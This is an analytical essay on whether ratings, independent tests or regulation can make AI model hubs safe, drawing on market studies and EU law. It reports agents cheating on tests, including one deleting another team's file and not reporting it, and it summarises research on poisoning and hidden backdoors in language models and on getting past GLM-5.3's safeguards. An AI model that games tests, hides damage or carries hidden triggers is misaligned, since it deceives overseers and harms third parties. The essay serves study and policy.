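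Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training text was enough to poison models of every size tested, though 100 was too few. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't dilute the effect, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Developers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models much harder to poison.

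Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and it did about as well on standard tests as a model without a backdoor. A tester who checked its refusals or general ability would have found nothing unusual.

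These experiments don't show that 250 web pages could compromise a finished commercial model. The largest model in the study is small by current standards, and the researchers didn't test whether backdoors planted during the first stage of training survive safety training. When they continued training on clean text, one backdoor slowly weakened. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known earlier experiment, found that backdoors persisted through safety training, more often in larger models. However, its researchers hadn't planted them during the first stage of training.

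The honesty condition doesn't cover a publisher who doesn't know about the poisoned documents. A valuable reputation gives such a publisher a reason to look for them but doesn't make them easy to find. A dishonest publisher can use as many poisoned examples as it likes.

### Recovering a trigger

Defenders have had some success against backdoors from poisoned data. Several methods search a model for inputs that set off suspicious behaviour and use them to work out the trigger. Kaneko asked whether an attacker could make this impossible by choosing a trigger rule that only the attacker can work out, just as only the owner of a secret key can sign a message.

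Kaneko proved that an attacker who relies on labelled training examples can't hide a backdoor's triggers from a defender who has equally many. The attacker teaches the model to recognise triggers by showing it labelled examples of triggers and of ordinary inputs. The defender could run the same training to get a model that recognises the triggers too. If the rule for telling them apart is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the attacker's model, and the backdoor doesn't work.

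Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. Kaneko gave the models two rules of the same form, one easy to learn and one based on a hard problem from cryptography. The attacker and the defender both improved together with more examples of the easy rule, but neither did better than chance on the hard rule. For rules of moderate complexity, the defender could use labels from an existing search method instead of exact labels, but needed more examples.

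Kaneko's result is encouraging for investigators who already know that something is wrong. They need examples of the trigger, which may come from testers' deliberate attacks or from incidents in real use, so user reports would be valuable even if they never changed a ranking. One report is unlikely to be enough, because the guarantee requires as many examples as the attacker used. The result is about recovering the trigger rule, and it doesn't help anyone decide whether a model has a backdoor.

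The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers in training or craft the training inputs around a secret. A model's publisher can edit the weights, unlike an outsider who plants documents on the web. Kaneko's reassuring result therefore applies least to an anonymous publisher who controls the whole training process, whom users have the least other reason to trust.

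### Safeguards after release

Misuse safety raises a different problem, because the dangerous ability may not be hidden. In isolated test environments, Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

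*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the model produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of this ability, succeeded in 56 of 410. The difference of six successes could easily be due to chance.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. So even an untouched copy of GLM-5.3 protects poorly against misuse, and a copy without safeguards complied with every harmful request in Anthropic's tests.

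Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but other testers have reached similar conclusions about the model's abilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment that Fasano and colleagues quote. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. The model also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the same abilities can help people defend computer systems.

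Scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ widely. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench. Anthropic's figure was 12%. The benchmark divides an attack into milestones, so Z.ai may have given credit for partial progress while Anthropic counted only complete attacks, or the two may have allowed the model different amounts of time. A visitor who saw either figure on a model's page would need to know how it was measured.

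Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai acknowledges it can't control how people modify or use its model once the weights are public. A good result on a test of safeguards therefore applies only to the exact files tested, and anyone can publish an altered copy the next day. Thousands of models on Hugging Face are already labeled uncensored, so testing them for refusals would give their users little new information.

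A test of dangerous abilities remains useful for longer. If the original model can write working attacks, investigators should assume that copies without safeguards can too, unless removing the safeguards damaged them. A publisher could therefore have the model's abilities tested without safeguards before deciding whether to release the weights.

### Leaderboards

Leaderboards are the most familiar way for outsiders to compare models. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) describes two types: one gives every model the same questions and ranks them by score, and the other collects votes. On LMArena, the best-known voting leaderboard, a user enters a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

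A rating system borrowed from chess turns the votes into a ranking. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons, and one with a 15-point lead about 52%. This is better than counting likes in two ways. Voters don't see the models' names, so they can't favour a famous one, and every vote for one model is a vote against another.

Publishers can still influence the result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of LMArena, reported that some large companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance variation in the ratings has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. Users would hardly notice such a small difference between models, but it could move the model up several places where ratings are close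 together.

If a leaderboard's fixed questions get into a model's training data, the model can score well without having the skill being tested. Sayed and Schuldt recommend private or regularly changing questions, but running tests is expensive, which is why large organisations support most current leaderboards. Sayed and Schuldt also warn that averages hide weaknesses. Similarly, 40 alarming comments about heroin hardly moved one darknet seller's score.

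Some models also cheat on tests without any help from their publishers. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, reports how 22 models did on a set of hacking exercises. The models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but auditors found cheating, such as looking up the published solution, in 37.1% of the passes. Without those passes, the average was 26.1%. Telling the models not to cheat reduced the cheating but didn't stop it. An earlier NIST audit found cheating in 0.3% of the records from a similar benchmark, so the amount of cheating found seems to depend heavily on the models, the tasks and how closely the auditors look.

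Neither type of leaderboard is designed to find backdoors. LMArena voters judge whether an answer is helpful, which is an experience quality (one that users can assess through use). A model with a well-hidden backdoor can still win their votes by giving helpful answers.

### Independent safety tests

Government institutes and private firms do something closer to what Energy Control did for drug buyers. In the United States, CAISI has examined several Chinese open-weight models. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested this model, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its safeguards were mixed, and CAISI found that they allowed the model to help develop attacks on software.

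The assessment was complete on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the release, so anyone could already have had the model for three weeks. Two weeks later, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published a joint assessment of another model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and outperformed GLM-5.2. A finding about which open model is most dangerous can therefore go out of date within a month.

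Testers also have less time to prepare than they used to. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. The tracker has reports on 78 model releases, open and closed. It includes tests of whether 54 models' safeguards hold against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, and of how often 20 models cheat when working as agents. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data.

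The cheating test runs each model through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), though two closed models did worse.

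Whoever asked for the extra space got it and might have given the agent five stars. The other team suffered the damage and may never find out which model caused it. Because the agent's shortcut looks like success, this kind of cheating can be a credence quality even when it happens in more than half of all runs.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards for prizes, under better conditions for finding faults than a hub's discussion page offers. In a contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 157,308 of them. All the successes came from 1,179 participants, an average of 133 each. Some participants could evidently find faults, but they were looking for them, with a clear definition of success and money to win, unlike users who download a model to summarise their email.

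### What share of models the tests reach

Gray Swan's tracker lists 78 releases, while Hugging Face hosts roughly three million models. If all 78 were open models on Hugging Face, they would make up about one in 38,000 of the models there. The true share is smaller because many of the 78 are closed. The cheating test covers at most one in 150,000 models on Hugging Face. CAISI's published assessments add few models, and private testers also have reason to examine most of those.

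Such a tiny share may be less alarming for misuse safety than it looks. Only the most capable models can help much with a cyberattack or a weapon, and governments and companies do test these. Most of the three million models are too weak to help much or descend from a few well-known originals.

The same defence doesn't work for behaviour safety, because a backdoor can do damage even in a weak model. Testers don't necessarily choose the most popular models. In September 2025 the most downloaded language model on Hugging Face was GPT-2, with 11.6 million downloads, according to Sayed and Schuldt. OpenAI released it in 2019, and nobody today would test whether it can help with weapons. But a tampered copy in a company's software could misclassify a message or leak a customer's data.

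### Which faults somebody can find

Testing works well for faults that occur at random. If a tester runs 10,000 ordinary prompts and sees no faults, the tester can be 95% confident that faults occur in fewer than about three in 10,000 similar prompts. Users can find wrong answers, broken files and needless refusals without formal testing.

Specialists are needed to find faults that look like good service or harm people other than the user. In Kouremetis, auditors had to go through 1,518 records of models at work to tell real solutions from cheating. Testing whether a model can attack a browser takes experts and an isolated environment, and the results are too dangerous to leave to curious users. Specialists can also recover some triggers once they have examples from an incident.

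Neither group can find a backdoor that a capable publisher has hidden on purpose. The 10,000 clean prompts are no evidence against one, because the attacker chooses a trigger prompt unlike any of them. No instrument can list everything a set of weights will do, whereas a laboratory can identify the main substances in a tablet even if nobody suspected them, though it may miss small traces.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore looked for remedies that don't depend on detection. Users could train the model a little further to try to disrupt a backdoor, but signature-based backdoors can survive this. They could add random noise to each input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it. The trainer could instead prove mathematically that it carried out the agreed training, using random numbers it didn't choose. This checks the training process rather than the finished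 model. However, it takes considerably more computation than the training itself and works only if the customer has specified the training method, which publishers of open models usually design themselves.

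## Ratings, expert tests and licences in legal markets

Darknet drug markets have no regulated counterpart, so nobody can measure how much regulation would have added beyond ratings. Some legal markets allow a comparison. For example, customers on one home-repair platform could see both reviews and licences, and eBay added a refund guarantee to a market that already had ratings. Cheated customers in these markets could also complain to the authorities or sue, so the comparisons test reputation with some legal support.

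### Baseball cards and bicycle helmets

In *Price, Quality and Reputation*, Jin and Kato (2005) recorded the ratings of eBay sellers of baseball cards, bought cards from them and had a professional grading company examine the cards. Nobody has systematically done the same for darknet drugs. A card's value depends heavily on its condition, which collectors grade out of 10, and an eBay buyer can't see a slightly worn corner in a blurry scan. Between December 2001 and March 2002, Jin and Kato bought ungraded cards, about half from sellers who claimed superb condition and the rest from sellers who claimed a lower condition or made no claim.

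Of the 100 cards in Jin and Kato's main analysis, four never arrived and seven were counterfeit. This fraud rate was higher than a typical buyer faced because they deliberately bought many cards advertised with bold claims. They estimated the risk of fraud across the whole online market for these cards at roughly 3%.

Ratings gave some warning of fraud. A seller's eBay score was the number of trading partners who left positive feedback minus the number who left negative feedback. Sellers who sent a fake or nothing had a typical score of about 45, compared with about 200 for the others. But among the 89 genuine cards, the seller's score was unrelated to the card's condition. The sample was large enough to make this informative, since Jin and Kato's estimates imply that doubling a seller's score would change the expected grade by less than a tenth of a point in either direction.

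Jin and Kato attribute this to the content of the feedback. Most of it concerned whether the deal had gone through promptly, and comments rarely mentioned the item. The score also counted all transactions equally, so a seller could build it up by buying cheap things. One seller completed seven sales, waited more than three weeks until eBay had deleted the details, and then cheated in 25 of the next 27 auctions, all within a week. The seller was using Tony76's method on a small scale, and the possibility of prosecution didn't prevent it.

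Buyers also paid more for cards with favourable descriptions that nobody had checked. In a separate set of auctions, ungraded cards whose sellers claimed a grade of 9 or 10 sold for 33% to 51% more than cards with lower claims. In the experiment, the genuine cards with the highest claims had an average grade of 7.30, against 7.37 for the rest, and nine of the 11 frauds came with those claims. The model cards on a hub are also written by the publisher, and models with longer model cards tend to have more downloads.

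Other eBay research is more favourable to reputation. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) had an established dealer sell matched batches of vintage postcards under both the dealer's usual name and new ones. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more under the usual name. The seller and the quality of the goods were the same, so the difference measures the value of the name itself, which gave the dealer something to lose.

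The design of a rating system also matters. In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers, which some sellers had used to punish buyers for complaining. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan found in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* that the overall quality of the marketplace then improved.

*Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared average user ratings for 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products. Of two products, the one with the higher user rating had the better test score only 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Many averages were based on too few reviews to be informative, yet consumers trusted them heavily.

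The products included child car seats, bicycle helmets and smoke alarms. Most people who review a helmet have never crashed in it. They can honestly report that it is light and comfortable, and give it five stars, without knowing whether it would protect their heads.

Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, replied that a low correlation is unsurprising, partly because consumers differ and use products in different circumstances. This objection is fair for a coffee maker, since a buyer may reasonably care more about its looks than a laboratory does, but much weaker for a smoke alarm, which everyone wants to go off in a fire. However, the 57% figure pools all the categories, so the figure for safety equipment alone might be higher or lower.

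Ratings also failed to predict products' second-hand prices, a result that doesn't depend on how Consumer Reports defines quality. Köcher and Köcher's *Should We Reach for the Stars?* later found the same weak link between ratings and test scores. *Beyond the Stars* (2025) describes fake reviews, unrepresentative reviewers and the difficulty of rating new products as well-known causes of error in ratings. The helmet case can be explained without them, because genuine reviews by ordinary owners would still miss a fault that appears only in a crash.

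### Refunds and warranties

*Reputation and Regulations* (2016) examines how eBay's buyer protection, which refunds customers when a purchase goes wrong, affected sellers with and without a badge for good service. After eBay introduced the protection, buyers paid a smaller premium to buy from sellers with the badge, presumably because they had less to fear from sellers without one. Sellers' quality also rose, and poor sellers left the market at a higher rate. The guarantee therefore partly replaced reputation, and it also improved on what reputation had achieved alone.

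Warranties and seller reputation also overlapped in eBay's used-car auctions. Che, Katayama and colleagues found in *Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience* that a warranty raised a car's price, but by less when the seller had a more established reputation. Experienced buyers were also willing to pay less for a warranty.

But guarantees can backfire. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied Eachnet, an early Chinese equivalent of eBay. In their model, protected buyers become more trusting, which attracts dishonest sellers and may lead them to cheat more often. The Eachnet data were consistent with this, since stronger protection led to less favourable evaluations. Who pays probably matters. If the platform refunds the buyer from its own funds, as eBay did in 2001 for parcels that never arrived, the dishonest seller may keep the money.

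Even a refund paid by the seller deters cheating only if the buyer notices the fault. Suppose a seller gains 200 by cheating and must refund the 200 if the buyer discovers it. The seller's expected gain is 20 if buyers discover 90% of cheating, but 190 if they discover 5%.

Since most models are free, a meaningful guarantee on a model hub would have to cover any damage the model causes, such as the cost of cleaning infected servers. A large company could offer that, but an anonymous publisher's promise would be worth little.

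### Licences for home repairs

The best evidence in favour of reputation systems comes from trades such as plumbing and electrical work. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied transactions on a large American home-improvement platform, which showed customers' reviews of each professional and whether the platform had verified the professional's licence.

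Demand on the platform responded more strongly to a professional's reviews than to a verified licence, and there was some evidence that customers saw the two as substitutes. A separate consumer survey supported these findings outside the platform.

Customers might undervalue licences, so Farronato and colleagues also compared states with different licensing requirements to see whether stricter rules led to better results. Stricter requirements were associated with less competition and higher prices, but with no increase in demand or customer satisfaction.

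The Cato Institute's *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?* reports that licensing also reduced the number of successful matches between customers and professionals on a digital platform. The institute generally favours less regulation, but the result is consistent with the higher prices that Farronato and colleagues found. More than a fifth of workers in the United States and in Europe are in occupations that require a licence, so even a small loss per job adds up.

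This seriously challenges the assumption that regulation must improve on ratings. The customers had both kinds of information and were spending their own money, often on work that costs far more than a baseball card. A licence requirement for publishers on a model hub could have similar drawbacks. It would exclude some students and hobbyists whose models are good, while large companies could easily meet it.

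The case for licences depends on faults that customers don't notice. A customer can see whether a tap still drips, but not whether an electrician has left a loose connection inside a wall. That connection could start a fire six years after the customer left a five-star review, and the victims may be new owners or neighbours. Measures of satisfaction, prices and demand would not capture this harm. Farronato and colleagues also compared stricter with laxer licensing, rather than with a world in which nobody could sue a bad builder.

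However, this argument shows only that licences could prevent hidden harm. Supporters of stricter licensing still need evidence that licensed electricians cause fewer fires. A licence is also a check on a person rather than a particular job, much as a hub's "Verified" badge is a check on an organisation rather than its files. If the examination doesn't test what goes wrong, or nobody inspects the work afterwards, customers may pay for the licence without getting any extra safety.

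### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Restaurant customers can judge how their food tastes but not how long the chicken was out of the fridge. Jin and Leslie (2005) argue in *The Case in Support of Restaurant Hygiene Grade Cards* that without regulation and inspection, some restaurants would probably neglect hygiene, and customers would have little idea that they had.

In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced letter grades that restaurants could display to customers. Cities within the county could require restaurants to display them, and most of the large cities soon did. Inspectors assign the grades, and customers punish restaurants with poor grades by eating elsewhere.

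Jin and Leslie's original 2003 study became the standard example of successful disclosure. They found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted grades. Participants cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates that later researchers identified.

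Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that the fall in illness had another cause. The original study covered 1995 to 1999. When Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records back to 1983, they found that admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994, during one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. The main source appeared to be a single egg ranch, and the outbreak hit much of Southern California but not the north. Illness in Los Angeles was therefore already falling when grading began, and the grades looked responsible because the original study compared Los Angeles with the whole state, including areas the outbreak had not reached.

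The problem is clearest in neighbouring Orange County, which has not graded restaurants in modern times. Its reported salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, from 20.3 to 12.0 cases per 100,000 people, while the rate in Los Angeles fell by 20%, from 20.0 to 16.1.

Ho and colleagues also ran the original statistical model on the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grades that year, which none had. The model produced about the same "effect" there as in Los Angeles. When they instead used those counties as the comparison group and corrected a fault in the model, the estimated effect of compulsory grades was zero. The margin of error was wide enough to include a fall in admissions of up to about 18% over the original five years. So there is no good evidence that the grades prevented illness, but a moderate benefit remains possible.

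In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the decline relative to central and northern California, but accepted that it was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the apparent effect was already present throughout it in the first three months of 1998, before inspectors could have visited most of the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles. A contaminated egg supply explains the regional pattern much better than diners' reactions to grade cards in Los Angeles.

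Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the other two findings of 2003, on inspection scores and customer behaviour, so the dispute doesn't affect them. But scores can rise for more than one reason. In New York City, 35% more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), whose headline also credits grading with a drop in illness. The Transparency Policy Project, however, cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Restaurant owners have good reason to argue with inspectors, because a lower grade can drive customers away.

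A grade also has to be where customers will see it. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment by the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco. When Yelp posted official hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell 12% compared with restaurants with better scores. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages cut those intentions by another 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive a second one.

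In San Francisco, the review site showed the results of official checks, which covered things diners couldn't see for themselves. A hub could show independent test results on a model's page in the same way. It might have to make them compulsory, because voluntary results can be hard to interpret. *Incomplete Disclosure* examines a voluntary grading system in which the better A-grade restaurants often didn't display their grades, apparently because they felt no need to prove anything, while weaker A's and good B's displayed theirs. If famous AI laboratories also withheld good results, users couldn't treat a missing safety test as a bad sign.

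### Private seals and private graders

Companies can also sell certification without any law behind it. The economist Benjamin Edelman studied seals that websites displayed to show they were trustworthy and found certified sites less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

This can happen without any corruption. Suppose there are 1,000 websites, of which 50 are dishonest, and a company grants its seal to nearly everyone who pays. Well-known honest sites don't need the seal, so only 10% of the 950 honest sites apply, but 40% of the dishonest ones do. The seal then appears on 95 honest sites and 20 dishonest ones. About 17% of the sites with the seal are dishonest, compared with about 3% of those without it, so a careful visitor should trust a site less if it has the seal.

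Professional grading of baseball cards had the same legal status as these seals, but collectors trusted it, with good reason. In May 2001, copies of a Ken Griffey Jr. card that a grading company had rated 10 sold on eBay for an average of $1,450. An ungraded copy whose seller claimed it was a 10 sold for about $94. Two-thirds of the auctions that Jin and Kato watched were for graded cards, and the buyers of graded cards were more experienced than other buyers.

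The graders charged between $6 and $20 per card, and the fee didn't depend on the grade. They sealed each card in a plastic case that was almost impossible to open without leaving traces, with a serial number that anyone could look up. A doubtful buyer could send the card to a rival company. Buyers would soon have caught a grader who gave every card a 10, and a 10 from that grader would have been worth no more than a seller's own claim.

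A file fingerprint could identify a tested AI model, much as the plastic case and serial number identify a graded baseball card. But a grader can see everything that determines a card's condition, whereas no tester can rule out a well-hidden backdoor in a model. If a testing company passed every model it was paid to examine, it might take years for anyone to show that its certificates were worthless. Seals certifying that a model behaves safely are therefore more likely to resemble the seals on the websites Edelman studied than the grades on baseball cards, unless someone regularly checks the testers by giving them models with planted faults.

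### Where each approach works better

As on darknet markets, ratings work best for faults that customers can see. They are poor measures of a card's exact condition or a helmet's strength, which customers lack the equipment or the occasion to test. The market for helmets could meet five of the six conditions for reputation, and ratings would still be unreliable if it failed the remaining one, that faults show after use.

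The severity of the harm also matters, because reviews expose a bad seller only after some customers have been harmed. Suppose ten bad sellers appear in a market each year, and each harms 20 customers before reviews identify the seller. If each victim loses $60 on a baseball card, the annual loss is $12,000. A licensing scheme that costs buyers $100,000 a year in higher prices would be a waste even if it stopped every fraud. If each victim instead spends $20,000 on hospital treatment, the loss is $4 million, and the same scheme covers its cost if it prevents one case in 40. Unlike the loss on a card, a death also cannot be made up for with a refund.

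Third, every outcome in these studies, apart from the hospital admissions, comes from the seller, the customer or the product. None of the studies measured harm to strangers, such as the neighbours of a badly wired house. This omission favours reputation, because a market can do very well on satisfaction and price while harming other people.

Model hubs therefore resemble different markets in different respects. They are most like home-repair platforms when it comes to a model's usefulness, because users can see whether the model translates well or writes working code. Licensing publishers would probably add cost without making users more satisfied.

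File safety is more like restaurant hygiene. Users can't see malicious code, but a specialist often can, at low cost, and a warning on the page can steer people away from the file. The same problems are likely to appear. Inspectors disagree, and a fall in infections after a hub introduces a warning might have another cause, such as the end of one attacker's campaign. A victim may also struggle to work out which download was responsible, as a diner with food poisoning struggles to identify the meal.

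Unsafe behaviour in a model is somewhat like a fault in a helmet, because it may stay hidden until the day it matters. But a laboratory can smash a helmet to see how it fails, while a tester who doesn't know what triggers a model's unsafe behaviour may be unable to produce it. Helmet buyers in the legal market have an expert check that model users don't yet have.

None of these markets closely matches misuse safety. The nearest comparison is probably the badly wired house, if the customer had asked for the dangerous wiring and was happy with it. Neither a refund nor a posted hygiene grade would protect the neighbours, and only a rule that applies regardless of what the customer wants could.

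## What the law requires of open models and their hosts

Most law on AI applies to the companies that develop the largest models. The European Union's main statute is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and was amended in July 2026. It has separate rules for AI *systems*, such as a program that sorts job applications, and for *general-purpose AI models*, which developers can build into many systems. A file of weights on a hub is normally a model rather than a system.

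### The AI Act's exemption for open models

Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much computation. Many of the smaller models on Hugging Face fall below this threshold, so the rules for general-purpose models don't cover them.

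The "provider" is whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers normally have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Providers of open models don't have to keep the documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative. To qualify for these exemptions, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and they can't charge for it. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of the training data, neither of which has much to do with safety. The Commission argues that open models support research and are transparent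 by nature. But this transparency doesn't reveal a well-hidden backdoor, so it is a weak reason to exempt providers from checking for one.

The exemption does not cover models that present "systemic risk", meaning that they are about as capable as the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model presents this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. According to the consolidated text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate the model (including by attacking its safeguards), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against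 theft and tampering, whether or not its weights are open.

These safety duties are legally binding, but the provider does the testing. The independent check comes from the Commission's AI Office, which has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission could also demand access to the most advanced models from 2 August, and that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. In the July amendment, lawmakers called on the Commission to give the office adequate staff and money (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

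### Whether EU law reaches the hub

A hub that only stores other people's models is not their provider under the EU's AI Act. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, considered whether it might be a "distributor", which also has duties under the Act, and warned that this would conflict with the EU's long-standing protection of websites that host users' uploads. The final Act avoids most of the conflict because it defines distributors as only those who supply AI systems, and it keeps the protection for hosts. The position is less clear for a hub that also runs models for visitors in web apps, as Hugging Face does, because this is closer to supplying systems.

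Hosts' protection from liability is now part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. A host isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it can become liable if it fails to act after somebody reports the material. Authorities can't require a host to monitor everything users upload. The host must apply its own terms of service proportionately.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to do much more, including assessing the risks their service creates and paying for an independent audit. Gorwa and Veale note that model hubs tend to fall below this threshold because relatively few developers use them directly, even if the models they download affect many other people. GitHub, a far larger site for sharing software, reported only 11 to 12 million monthly EU users in 2023. Hugging Face has 18 million registered users worldwide,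 so it is probably well below the threshold too, although visitors without an account can also count toward it.

It is also unclear when a model counts as illegal material. Gorwa and Veale argue that if a model has memorised an illegal image and reproduces it in response to a simple prompt, hosting the model is much like hosting the image. A model that could merely produce illegal material is harder to classify. They say a hub could judge such a model by its publisher's intent, its known uses, or its likely uses. The first is the easiest to apply, which may be why Hugging Face's policy uses words such as "designed". The last two would require staff who can investigate how people use a model after downloading it.

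The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, but most other obligations start on 11 December 2027. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* explains that the Act defines software as the part of an information system that consists of "computer code". A pickle file arguably fits that definition because it contains instructions, but a file that holds only weights may not.

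The Act is aimed at commercial products, so it excludes volunteers who give software away without making money from it. It places lighter duties, such as adopting a security policy, on "stewards", organisations that provide lasting support for open-source projects meant for commercial use. An industry coalition still considers the status of stewards unresolved, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance*. Under the Act's preamble, merely hosting software in an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market. Hugging Face may therefore have duties for software it writes itself, but probably not for its users' uploads.

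### An anonymous upload, step by step

Suppose a company publishes an open model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An anonymous account downloads it, removes its refusals by briefly training it further, and uploads the result to a hub as an improved version.

Whether the uploader becomes a provider depends mainly on how much computation the modification used. In the Commission's view, the uploader becomes one only if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so training a 100-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A third of the original's computation is 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a million times as much.

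Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* reports that the threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model's training compute is unknown. The uploader's compute is far below this threshold too.

A lawyer could still argue that the uploader is a provider. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and Technology's Legal Edge notes that whether a change is significant depends on the individual case. Removing the refusals takes very little computation but changes the risk a great deal. But the Act applies to a model, even a free one, only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", and an anonymous hobbyist can deny having any business.

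On the Commission's reading, the duties come out as follows.

| Who | Before the copy goes online | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the original | Has to have tested the original and reduced its systemic risks | Must report serious incidents involving its model |
| Anonymous uploader | No duty to check anything | No duty under the model rules, though criminal law applies |
| Hub | No duty to check anything | Must deal with reports of illegal material and apply its own terms |
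| AI Office | No approval needed | Can investigate the original developer, but needn't test the copy |
| Company that builds the copy into a product | – | Depends on the product, with many duties starting in late 2027 or 2028 |
| Private user | – | No duty to check anything |

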